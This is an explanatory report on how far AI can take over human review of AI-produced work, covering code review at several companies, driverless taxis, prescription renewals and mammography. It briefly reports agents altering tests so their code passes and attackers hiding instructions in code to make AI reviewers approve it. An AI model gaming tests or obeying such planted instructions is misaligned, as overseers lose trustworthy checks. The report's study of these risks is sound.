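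The rise from 8 to 45 in a single quarter may partly reflect a difference in measurement. The first figure counts merged code, while the filing does not define a contribution or give the share of the code that went into use without human changes. Definitions can change such figures substantially. Redwood Research's earlier analysis, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, put AI's share at about 50% of merged lines but closer to 90% of code that was at all useful, including scripts run only once.

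People's own estimates of what they gain from AI are far lower than either figure for code. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI had made them three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. In a poll of 130 people, Anthropic's research staff gave a higher estimate for their output.

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code contributed per Anthropic engineer, third quarter of 2026 | over 45 times the 2024 level |
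| Code merged per Anthropic engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level |
| Output, by Anthropic research staff's own estimate, March 2026 | 4 times the level without AI |
| Speed, by METR respondents' own estimate | 3 times |
| Value of work, by METR respondents' own estimate | 1.4 to 2 times |

These rows cover different people and periods, so the differences between them are approximate. The rows are still in the expected order, because a line of code has no fixed value. An agent may use 200 lines where a careful programmer would use 50, and an engineer can improve a program by deleting code. When METR compared one staff member's committed code with the estimated amount of work done each day, lines of code explained only about 46% of the variation.

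People also take on less valuable work when AI makes code easier to write. METR checked eight pull requests by one staff member and found that the person would not have done about 47% of the estimated work without AI. Epoch AI makes a similar point about the code behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some of that code might have been too expensive to write without AI, so counting the hours people would have needed to write it exaggerates the gain.

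Some of the extra work is useful, though. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fall in errors is a much better measure of the benefit than the number of lines of code, and it is quick to confirm, but it would not show whether the fixes had introduced faults elsewhere.

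The code figures are more useful as evidence about review than about value. If an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024, 45 times as much would be 4,500, or more than nine lines for every minute of an eight-hour day. Nobody could read code properly at that speed and also direct the agents that write it. Even in June, when the reported increase was only eightfold, Anthropic described human code review as a new bottleneck. The company was already using an automated reviewer to read proposed changes before they could be merged.

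## Can AI reviewers take over the checking?

Anthropic responded to its shortage of reviewers by having Claude read most of the code that Claude writes. An automated check blocks dangerous commands far more reliably than people do. Finished work is harder to judge, because a faulty change can look ordinary. Nearly all the evidence on AI review of finished work comes from software.

### From draft to approval

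*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes the review process at Anthropic. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude builds the program and runs the tests, and a second agent reads the change without having seen the first agent's work on it. Once the pull request is open, the tests run again on several platforms. Several agents search the change for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on whether each reported bug is real, and the system ranks the remaining findings by severity. A separate pass looks for security holes. A failed test or an unresolved finding blocks the merge.

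A classifier then estimates the risk of the change and requires approval from zero, one or two people. Some code always needs a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude*, by the developer paddo (2026), lists examples including billing and the automatic updater, and adds that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. After the merge, Anthropic's staff use the new version first, and the team can quickly switch off a faulty feature or restore the old code.

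Agents can also keep reviewing and revising a change indefinitely. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, so the AI reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

In November 2026, Anthropic launched a similar set of agents for customers, called Claude Ship. Pogorelec (2026) describes them in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*. One agent looks for bugs. A second fixes failed tests and responds to review comments, but cannot approve or merge anything. A third applies an approval policy that the customer writes, which can let Claude approve routine changes and reserve others for people. According to Anthropic's *Claude Ship* page, customers also choose how many people each change needs and whether its author counts as one. Anthropic advises most customers to begin in a mode where Claude posts its decisions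 but approves nothing, so they can compare its decisions with their reviewers'.

### Help for a reviewer, or a replacement

AI can help human reviewers check faster or replace them for some of the work. If AI comments halved the six-minute check on a 60-minute report, the ceiling would rise from 10 to 20 times the unaided output. If AI instead approved 58% of the reports alone and people spent six minutes on each of the rest, the ceiling would be about 24 times. A ceiling remains in both cases because people still check a fixed share of the work.

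Most developers seem to use AI to help with their own reviews. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 others there. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI for review. Among users who described how they used it, 79% had it help them understand a pull request, and 46% had it draft comments and chose which ones to post. Only 23% let it post comments automatically. Most thought AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%).

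But Newman and colleagues found that using AI for review was not linked to less difficulty in keeping up with the volume of pull requests. This held for all four measures they tested, which covered whether and how often people used AI for review or saw its comments. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not.

AI review may still save time despite this finding. People with the longest queues have the most reason to try it, and one interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour day. Suppose AI halves the time a review takes, but only people with three times the usual load use it. They would still spend 1.5 times as long on reviews as everyone else, so AI users would appear to struggle more in a survey. The comparison also lacks a clean control group, because 93% of respondents had reviewed pull requests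 that a review bot had commented on. Even people who never used AI themselves may have benefited from it.

The survey is better evidence that AI review had not solved the problem at this company by August 2026. Although AI review was widely used, 56% of respondents said keeping up had become harder since their colleagues began writing code with AI, and 22% said it had become easier. To find out how much time AI review saves, the company would have to give it to randomly chosen teams and compare their queues with those of the other teams.

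The developers' complaints suggest why the help is limited. Among them, 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 53% said that the comments were too long or complicated at least that often. A reviewer who does not trust the AI to find everything must read the code as well as the comments. The developers' favourite remedy was for authors to review their own changes, by hand or with AI, before asking a colleague to review them.

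Other organisations also commonly rely on AI review. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner describes, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that those agents had written. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI review and so benefits if companies worry about agents checking their own work. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it, and 74% said a person always or usually verified what an AI reviewer flagged. Verifying those flags removes false alarms but does not reveal the faults that the AI missed.

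### When the reviewer has the author's blind spots

Suppose 10% of the work that agents produce is faulty. If an AI reviewer's errors are unrelated to the agent's and it misses 20% of the faults, 2% of all the work will be faulty but pass review. If the reviewer tends to make the same errors as the agent and misses 60% of the faults, that figure rises to 6%. For example, an agent that reads 03/04 on an invoice as 4 March when the supplier meant 3 April will probably read it the same way when it reviews the entry.

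A company could easily mistake the second case for the first. If it tests the reviewer on faults that people made, it may measure a miss rate of 20% and expect 200 faulty items in every 10,000 to get through, when the actual number is 600. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence in this way.

Shared blind spots also make a human check worth more, because the AI reviewer leaves more faults to find. Suppose a person reviews the work an AI reviewer has passed and catches 39% of the remaining faults, as the programmers did in the earlier test with planted faults. If each fault causes a loss of $1,000, the human check prevents an average loss of about $8 per item produced when the AI reviewer missed 20% of the faults, and about $23 when it missed 60%. A company that wrongly assumes its AI reviewer is independent will therefore drop human checks too soon.

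One remedy is to use a different model as the reviewer. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a controlled experiment. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, then each model reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected one.

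| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Faulty drafts fixed | Sound drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 failed to fix 36% of its own faulty drafts, while Claude failed to fix only 21% of them. Claude's independence may explain the difference, but so may its greater programming skill. On Claude's drafts, GPT-5.5 fixed no more faults than Claude did and broke many more correct programs. Ten faulty drafts are too few to say much about blind spots, and both models are now out of date. Still, the results show that a different model is useful only if it is also good at the task, or at least unable to overwrite good work without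 a test.

Evidence from everyday programming is more favourable to mixing models. paddo found 51 cases in which another company's model reviewed a change after Claude had. In 29 of them, the second model found a serious bug, such as a refund counted twice after a payment timed out. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong. The logs do not show how many of the bugs a second review by Claude would have found, and some bugs entered the code between the two reviews. But in paddo's separate tests, Claude Opus made the same two mistakes on one change in all four attempts, while a Google model avoided them every time.

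Different AI reviewers also tend to notice different things. *Agentic Code Review* describes an engineer who ran four AI review products on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places in the code that they flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one product, and none by all four. Each product missed a lot if most of these findings were real. But if many were trivial or wrong, the low overlap is weaker evidence of missed bugs, and people would have had to sort through the findings.

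Another remedy is to have a person or a separate agent write the tests from the original request, without seeing the code. An agent that misunderstood the request will probably repeat the mistake in its own tests. *Agentic Code Review* also warns that agents sometimes change what a program does and then alter the test so that it passes. A machine-checked proof gives stronger assurance than tests, but only if somebody can state exactly what the program must do.

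Checks against real results do not depend on any model's judgement. The invoice company can compare each payment with the purchase order and the delivery record, and a software team can release a change to a few users and watch for failures. Anthropic also adds every past incident to a set of test cases for its AI reviewer, and rejects any change to the reviewer that does not raise its score. These checks work best for faults that show up quickly and do little harm. One of the bugs that Claude passed in paddo's logs let a user read another user's files. Such a bug might cause no visible failure, and restoring the old code would not make the files private again.

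### Changes that no person approves

Meta uses AI to replace human reviewers for some code changes. According to Adams and colleagues, a model first estimates how likely each change is to cause harm. An AI reviewer then reads the code and approves it only if every part is on a list of safe kinds of change, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and the reviewer's confidence is at least eight out of ten. An agent-written change qualifies if its type has a clean 60-day record and it is in the less risky half of all changes. For changes written by people, the default cutoff is the safest 5%.

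The system has merged more than 331,000 changes. Engineers reversed them a third as often as other changes, and they caused serious incidents one fiftieth as often. However, Meta sent only the safer changes through the system, which alone could explain much of the difference. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk model with an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. Changes in that 10% would be 13.5 times as likely as the rest to cause an incident.

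The web-hosting company Vercel made a fairer comparison. Its *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a model that labels each pull request as high or low risk. Low-risk changes can merge without human review, although engineers may still request it. Vercel reversed none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review and two of the 513 that a person reviewed anyway. Engineers may have requested reviews for the changes they were least sure about, and reversals reflect only the faults that somebody noticed. Even so, human review of these changes was evidently not preventing many reversals.

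Vercel's experiment is weaker evidence that AI can find bugs, because its classifier judges how dangerous a change could be and does not look for mistakes. Before the experiment, people had approved more than half of all pull requests without a comment, so Vercel may have mostly removed reviews that had little effect. Afterwards, each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to about five, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. The classifier had marked the only change that caused an incident as high risk, and a person had then approved it.

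On Anthropic's Claude Code team, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. The total number of reversals may still have risen, since twice as many changes at 60% of the old rate would mean 20% more reversals. The agents writing the code may also have improved over those months, which could explain part of the fall in the rate. Osmani, Lunt and Wang treat reversals and incidents as the limit on how far they can cut human review, since time saved on reading is no gain if people spend it on repairs.

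### Should human code review end?

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argued in *The End of Code Review* that AI agents should take over routine review entirely. In Monperrus's view, review worked because authors and reviewers worked at similar speeds, which is no longer true once agents write the code. Monperrus later summarized this as the rule "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". Monperrus also held that agents could serve the other purposes of review, such as explaining a change to any colleague who asks.

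Monperrus would still have people approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible. Several agents based on different models would have to agree to approve any other change. As evidence that this could work, the paper cites agents' success rate at repairing known bugs, which rose rapidly from under 2% to more than 80%. But fixing a bug that somebody has described is easier than noticing an unreported one. Monperrus also concedes that an attacker could hide instructions in the code that make an AI reviewer approve it, and that no complete defence exists. Vercel limits this risk by never automatically approving changes from unfamiliar contributors and by requiring human review for protected parts of the code.

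Some teams go further than Monperrus proposes. Newman and colleagues quote the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." *Agentic Code Review* describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone, submits about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading the code. Chen writes detailed plans for the agents and uses an automated check before each merge. The figures from Meta, Vercel and Anthropic are little help in judging how safe these practices are, because all three companies kept human reviewers for their riskiest changes.

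The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) objects in *The Final Bottleneck* that machines cannot bear responsibility, so people must be able to understand what they ship. He expects AI to routinely review AI-written code, but fears that people will then approve the results each morning without understanding them. A team that cannot keep up with reviewing can instead accept less work. The open-source project Pi automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers do not already trust.

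Ronacher is less certain that this arrangement will last. When textile production moved into factories, responsibility for a bad piece of cloth passed from the weaver to the factory, which replaced it. Software companies might take responsibility in the same way, by repairing faults and compensating customers, without anyone reading the code. Many engineers already separate responsibility from review. Kerner reports that respondents to the LeadDev survey considered a case where one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. 48% held the person who requested the change accountable, and only 14% the person who approved it.

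But the person who requested a change may not understand it either. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 49% said authors were unable to explain or justify their changes more often than before AI, and 26% said less often. This supports Ronacher's objection, because someone who cannot explain a change will struggle to repair it when it fails. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's Claude Code team, nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code. The team relies partly on being able to undo mistakes quickly, which is reasonable when a mistake breaks a menu but much less so when it leaks customer data.

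The security organisation OWASP and the Debian software project reject even the moderate version of Monperrus's proposal and require human review of every pull request. Vercel's results suggest that this wastes reviewers' time on small, reversible changes. Monperrus also wants a person to decide on dangerous changes, so the practical disagreement is mostly about whether a classifier can identify them. In Meta's example, 40% of the changes that cause incidents are outside the 10% rated riskiest, so people who read only that 10% would never see them.

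## Which tasks escape the review bottleneck?

Meta and Vercel sort code changes by risk and let the safest ones skip human review. A company or a regulator can also let a whole kind of work skip it, such as driving a taxi or renewing a prescription. Whether that is sensible depends on how people or machines can tell whether the work is good, and on what happens when it isn't.

### Two costs and four zones

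Catalini and colleagues, who see human verification as the limit on growth, sort tasks by two costs. In simplified form, these are:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience

A task is difficult, in this sense, if its result depends on many things that are expensive to measure. Computing power and knowledge grow quickly, so the cost to automate falls quickly. The cost to verify falls only if results become known sooner or the people checking have more experience, which helps them foresee results. But experience also raises wages. An expert who judges twice as fast as a novice and earns three times as much per hour makes verification 50% more expensive.

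A company automates a task if a machine can do it for less than a person's wage. It can afford to verify the result if checking costs less than its verification budget, which is the most it would pay to be sure the result is correct. Tasks fall into four zones, depending on whether they meet each of these two conditions.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
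| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Writing a short program that visibly works or fails |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Recommending which start-ups to invest in |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Persuading two rival founders to merge their companies |

Catalini and colleagues contrast a compiler error, which shows up in milliseconds, with a venture capital investment, whose outcome isn't known for years. An agent can write an investment recommendation in minutes, so it could write thousands more before anyone knows whether the first was right.

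As computing gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom half of the table to the top half. A cheap repair robot would move pipe repair into the safe industrial zone, because anyone can see whether a pipe still leaks. An agent that could negotiate mergers would move that task into the runaway risk zone, where companies are tempted to use unverified work. If machines could do everything cheaply, the share of work both automated and verified would equal the share people could afford to verify.

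Suppose machines can cheaply do 70% of tasks, people can afford to verify 60%, and 45% of tasks meet both conditions. The runaway risk zone, where machines can cheaply do the work but people can't afford to verify it, then contains 25% of tasks. Catalini and colleagues mostly track the difference between the 70% and the 60%, which they call the measurability gap. That gap is only 10 points here because it subtracts the 15% of tasks in the human artisan zone, which people can afford to verify but machines can't cheaply do. They acknowledge that this subtraction hides some of the risk. The 25% is the better measure of danger.

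The theory fits the early spread of generative AI, which was first widely used for chat, images and short code, all of which people could judge in seconds. It helps less in deciding whether a particular task needs review. The formula counts the whole wait for a result as a cost of verification, on the grounds that the expert is liable until the result is known. But an engineer can check a bridge's calculations in a few weeks, although the bridge has to stand for a century. The formula also leaves out checks by machine, which Catalini and colleagues count as part of doing the work.

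A more serious weakness is that the model gives unverified work no value and treats it as a drain on the economy. A chatbot that answers 95% of questions correctly is worth something even if nobody checks its answers. The model is much better suited to work where one hidden error can do great damage than to tasks like answering questions about opening hours.

Better monitoring tools and records of past failures can shorten the time people need to check AI's work, according to the research paper summarized in MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026). The summary, however, describes this time as fixed by biology.

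### Five questions about a task

Separating the things that the cost to verify combines gives a more practical test:

1. *How long does a check take?* A clerk can compare a draft entry with an invoice in three minutes. Confirming a new scientific result may take longer than producing it.
2. *Can a machine do the check?* It must be reliable, and it should not share the blind spots of the agent that did the work.
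3. *What does an error cost?* The cost includes harm to customers and bystanders as well as to the company.
4. *Can someone undo it?* A company can reverse a refund, but not a leak of medical records.
5. *How soon does the result show?* If results arrive quickly, the company can measure its error rate and stop a faulty system before it does much damage.

A task escapes the review bottleneck if a machine can reliably check the work, since human review then no longer limits output. Without such a check, a company can still stop approving each item if errors are cheap and easy to undo, because review would then cost more than it saved. Quick human review raises the limit on output but doesn't remove it, because a person still handles each item.

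If errors are expensive or permanent, the company needs evidence that they are rare. That usually requires many similar cases whose results arrive soon. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and the results arrive by evening, the company can measure its error rate well within a week, but if it makes one decision a year, nobody will know the rate in time to use it. The error rate only has to be low compared with that of the people who would otherwise do the work.

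### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, a machine can do almost all of the checking. A formal proof is written in a language so precise that a program, called a proof checker, can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. The checker applies the same rules whether a person or an agent wrote the proof. Failed attempts use some computing time, but they harm nobody and don't make a later correct proof any less valid.

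Two large projects in 2026 showed how much computer checking helps. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. In October, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents directed by the company's staff produced the computer-checked version in 24 days.

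Requiring people to approve this work by reading it would have delayed it for years. A mathematician who carefully checked 10 pages a day would need 1,500 working days, or about six years, to check 15,000 pages. The project also exposed errors that human reviewers had missed in the published arguments, though most were minor.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. If an agent stated Fermat's Last Theorem only for n = 4, the proof checker would accept a correct proof, such as one based on Fermat's own, but the theorem would remain unproved for other exponents. That mistake is easy to spot because Fermat's statement fits on one line. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to state because it requires definitions of several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. If an agent defined one of the families so broadly that it included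 every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivially true and therefore useless.

The amount of human review therefore depends on the length of the statement and its definitions instead of the length of the proof. If the definitions filled 50 pages, the same mathematician could check them in five days, 300 times faster than reading the whole proof. A reviewer must also check that the proof does not rest on an extra unproved assumption, but software can list the assumptions.

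Machine-checked proof can replace human review only when people can say exactly what they want. A programmer can define a correctly sorted list in a line or two and have a machine prove that a program always produces one, but nobody can define a fair refund or a persuasive report that precisely. Even in mathematics, a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem was worth proving.

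### Taxis that nobody approves

Driverless taxis have several features that make the review bottleneck hard to escape. A crash can kill someone, and nobody can undo it. A remote reviewer can't approve each turn of the wheel because the approval would come too late. While a company tests its cars with a safety driver, that driver has to watch the whole trip. The review share is then 100%, so the company saves no driving labour until it runs the cars without a safety driver.

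Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, spent more than a decade testing before it opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. Driving is well suited to this kind of testing because most serious errors are obvious at once. In a 2025 study, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, a team that included Waymo researchers, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury, though such crashes were too rare for a precise estimate.

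People now help only when a car needs advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per person, but many of the cars are parked or charging. The fleet drives more than four million miles a week. If cars in service average 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 are on the road at once, or about 23 per person.

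At 400,000 rides a week, each remote assistance worker on duty covers about 34 rides an hour. That is less than two minutes of human time per ride on average, including time spent waiting for requests, whereas a taxi driver works for the whole ride and the time between passengers. This is a very large cut in driving labour, although the calculation leaves out cleaners, mechanics and engineers.

The office of Senator Edward J. Markey published an investigation of seven driverless-vehicle companies. It considers their reliance on remote workers a risk to safety, privacy and national security, and questions how autonomous the cars are. Waymo told the senator that its staff advise the cars but do not steer or drive them, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Some staff in the United States can prompt a stopped car to move forward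 at two miles an hour to leave a traffic lane, but they had done so only in training. Markey is right that the cars still depend on people, but they do so much less than an ordinary taxi and in a different way, because a car on a normal trip does not need anyone's approval to proceed.

This dependence becomes a bottleneck when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat such a junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo said a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that the delayed replies added to congestion. Average workload is therefore a poor guide to how many remote staff a fleet needs.

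Even at four million miles a week, measuring the rarest errors takes a long time. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles. To rule out a rate of one per 100 million with 95% confidence, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death, which would take 75 weeks at that pace. By then the company will have updated its software, so some of those miles will have been driven on older versions. A software fault can also affect all 3,000 cars on the same day, whereas a tired taxi driver endangers only the people nearby.

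### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying to phase out human approval of some prescription renewals. In January 2026, the state agreed to let an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The system cannot start patients on new drugs, change doses or renew controlled substances, and each renewal covers 30, 60 or 90 days.

The patient proves their identity and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The system compares the photograph with a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it approves the renewal. Otherwise, or if the patient asks, it sends the case to a doctor. Pharmacists can also refer any renewal to a doctor.

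The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how review should decline:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

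Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the system recommended renewing 72. The first doctor to review them agreed with about 66 of the 72 and wanted more information on the rest. A second doctor accepted most of those, which left about two that neither doctor accepted. Doctors thought the system had been too cautious with about nine of the other 28 requests.

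The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a reasonable standard, but agreement does not show that a prescription renewal was safe. The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a stomach ulcer, both the AI and the doctor could approve a blood thinner that had become dangerous. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, and its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to patients' full medical records.

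About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page about the agreement. But a doctor had authorised every prescription, so this record can't show what would have happened without the doctors.

The planned samples are also small for a decision about safety. If doctors found no seriously harmful renewal among the first 250 patients, the state could rule out a rate of 1.2% or more with 95% confidence. If they found none among 1,250, it could rule out a rate of 0.24% or more. But if one renewal in 10,000 caused serious harm, the chance of seeing even one case among those 1,250 would be only 12%. An audit of later renewals would help if someone learned what happened to the patients. A patient harmed months later might see a different doctor, who might never connect the harm with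 the renewal.

In its letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Its head, the family doctor Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that patients' conditions have often changed when he sees them after six months (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The American College of Physicians adds that a renewal request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. These objections are stronger for blood thinners than for a drug that rarely does harm. The state has responded partly by removing several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

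The possible saving is easier to estimate than the risk. In the third phase, doctors would handle the 28 of every 100 requests that the system did not approve, plus four to seven of the 72 it did. That is about a third of all requests, so if each took as long as before, the same doctors could cover about three times as many. If the system also approved the nine requests it had been too cautious about, they could cover about four times as many. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the system in this way. He also told Perrone that he expects AI eventually to let each doctor manage thousands more patients, though automating renewals alone would not achieve that.

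In July, Doctronic expected to move to automatic renewals soon, but in August doctors were still approving every renewal. Utah was meanwhile extending its experiment to other companies, and by October it covered four, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*. One of them, Legion Health, must also have a doctor review its first 250 requests. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion's system to pass a patient to a person immediately if it detects pregnancy, suicidal thoughts or severe side effects.

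### One reader instead of two

The best evidence on reducing human review in medicine comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system first scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the lower-risk scans, and two read the highest-risk ones.

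ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites two earlier trial results, a 44% cut in reading work and a 29% rise in detected cancers. The cut is close to the 50% maximum that the trial's design allowed, because at least one person still had to read every scan. Screening 100 women takes 200 readings with two readers per scan and 100 with one. The trial needed about 112, so a better AI system could remove only about 12 more unless the hospital let some scans go without a human reader.

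Finding more cancers is not enough to show that screening has improved, since some might never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson's full results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), therefore count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These include cancers that the readers missed. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

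The difference is about 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other, which could easily be due to chance, though press coverage presented it as a 12% reduction. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not appreciably worse, and it did. Both groups also had the same rate of false alarms, about 15 per 1,000 healthy women, based on the 98.5% specificity that epocrates reports for each. Together with the reduced workload, these results are good evidence for replacing the second reader on most scans.

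The trial is much weaker evidence for replacing the remaining radiologist. No group had its scans read by AI alone, so the results can't show how many cancers the single radiologist caught that the AI would have missed. Gommers and colleagues conclude that clinics could consider AI-supported screening. In a news release from *The Lancet*, which published the results, Gommers suggested that such screening could free radiologists for other work and shorten waiting times (quoted in AJMC, 2026).

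The trial also shows that approval can lag behind new versions of an AI system when results take years. The last women joined in December 2022, the researchers had to wait two years for interval cancers to appear, and the full results came out in January 2026. By then the AI system they had tested was several years old. A hospital that installs a newer version must either assume that it is at least as good or wait for the results of another trial.

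### Mistakes that cost little

In routine customer service, companies can skip approval because most errors do little harm, even if they don't know the error rate precisely. If a chatbot misunderstands a question about a delivery, the customer can ask again or reach a person, and the company can correct a wrong refund the next day.

The payments company Klarna published figures for its AI assistant in February 2024. In its first month the assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Nobody approved its replies. Customers rated it about as highly as human staff. Repeat enquiries fell by 25%, which suggests it solved more of the problems, and the average time to deal with a request fell from 11 minutes to under two.

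Those were the company's own figures, and they covered one month. In 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person. The early figures did not capture something that mattered to customers. Klarna could reverse its decision in a way that a hospital cannot after missing a cancer.

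Resolution rates are easy to overstate. Intercom, which sells a customer service agent called Fin, counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help, so a customer who gives up in frustration can count as a success. Repeat enquiries and complaints over the following weeks are better measures, and a company can also check a sample of conversations for wrong answers.

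Review can cost more than the errors it prevents. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812, including interest and fees, after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. If a chatbot made a mistake of that size once in 1,000 conversations, the average loss would be 81 cents per conversation. Paying an employee C$30 an hour to spend two minutes checking each conversation would cost C$1 per conversation, so review would lose money even if it caught every such mistake.

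As with suppliers' bank details, the calculation favours review when a customer asks to change the bank account for their payments. A company can let the agent answer questions and issue small refunds while a person reviews account changes. The test therefore works better on particular actions than on a category as broad as "customer service".

### Strategy, research and rare emergencies

*Strategy* does not escape the bottleneck, mainly because its results take so long to appear. If an agent recommends that a supermarket chain expand into Brazil, the directors may not know for five years whether this was wise, and even then they will not know how the alternative would have turned out. They also cannot learn the agent's error rate from previous cases, because few companies face the same choice twice. Reversing the decision would mean closing shops and dismissing staff.

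Review time limits the value of agents less in strategy work than in invoice processing. A company needs one good strategy rather than 1,000 a day, so its directors can spend weeks on it. A faster agent would help them by comparing more options and gathering better evidence. Approval would be a minor constraint even if it took a hundred times as long as the agent's work.

*Novel research* is often slow to check, and a machine often can't do the checking. If an agent reports that a compound slows tumour growth, another laboratory may have to repeat the experiment, which could take as long as the original work. The review share is then about 100%, and the ceiling is one. Reading the paper is faster but may not reveal that the agent analysed the wrong samples. But some research is easier to check. A proof checker can verify a new proof, and a new algorithm that is supposed to be faster can be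 timed in minutes. Agents are likely to produce usable results soonest in fields with such checks, which may not be the fields that need results most.

*Rare, high-stakes judgements* do not escape the bottleneck, because errors do serious harm and are hard to undo. An official who waits too long to evacuate a city before a hurricane could cause deaths, but an unnecessary evacuation also kills people and makes residents less willing to leave the next time. The outcome is known within days, but a city may face this decision once in a decade, so nobody can collect enough cases to measure an agent's error rate. Simulated hurricanes can provide thousands of cases, but only for the kinds of storm and public reaction that the designers thought to include.

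## How much value is forgone by requiring human approval?

Requiring human approval forgoes value even when reviewers do it well. The value forgone is what a company or an economy would gain by dropping the requirement, minus the losses that approval would have prevented. Estimates of the gain differ enormously, partly because people confuse two measures: the labour a company would save by ending review while keeping output fixed, and the extra output the same staff could deliver if they no longer had to check everything.

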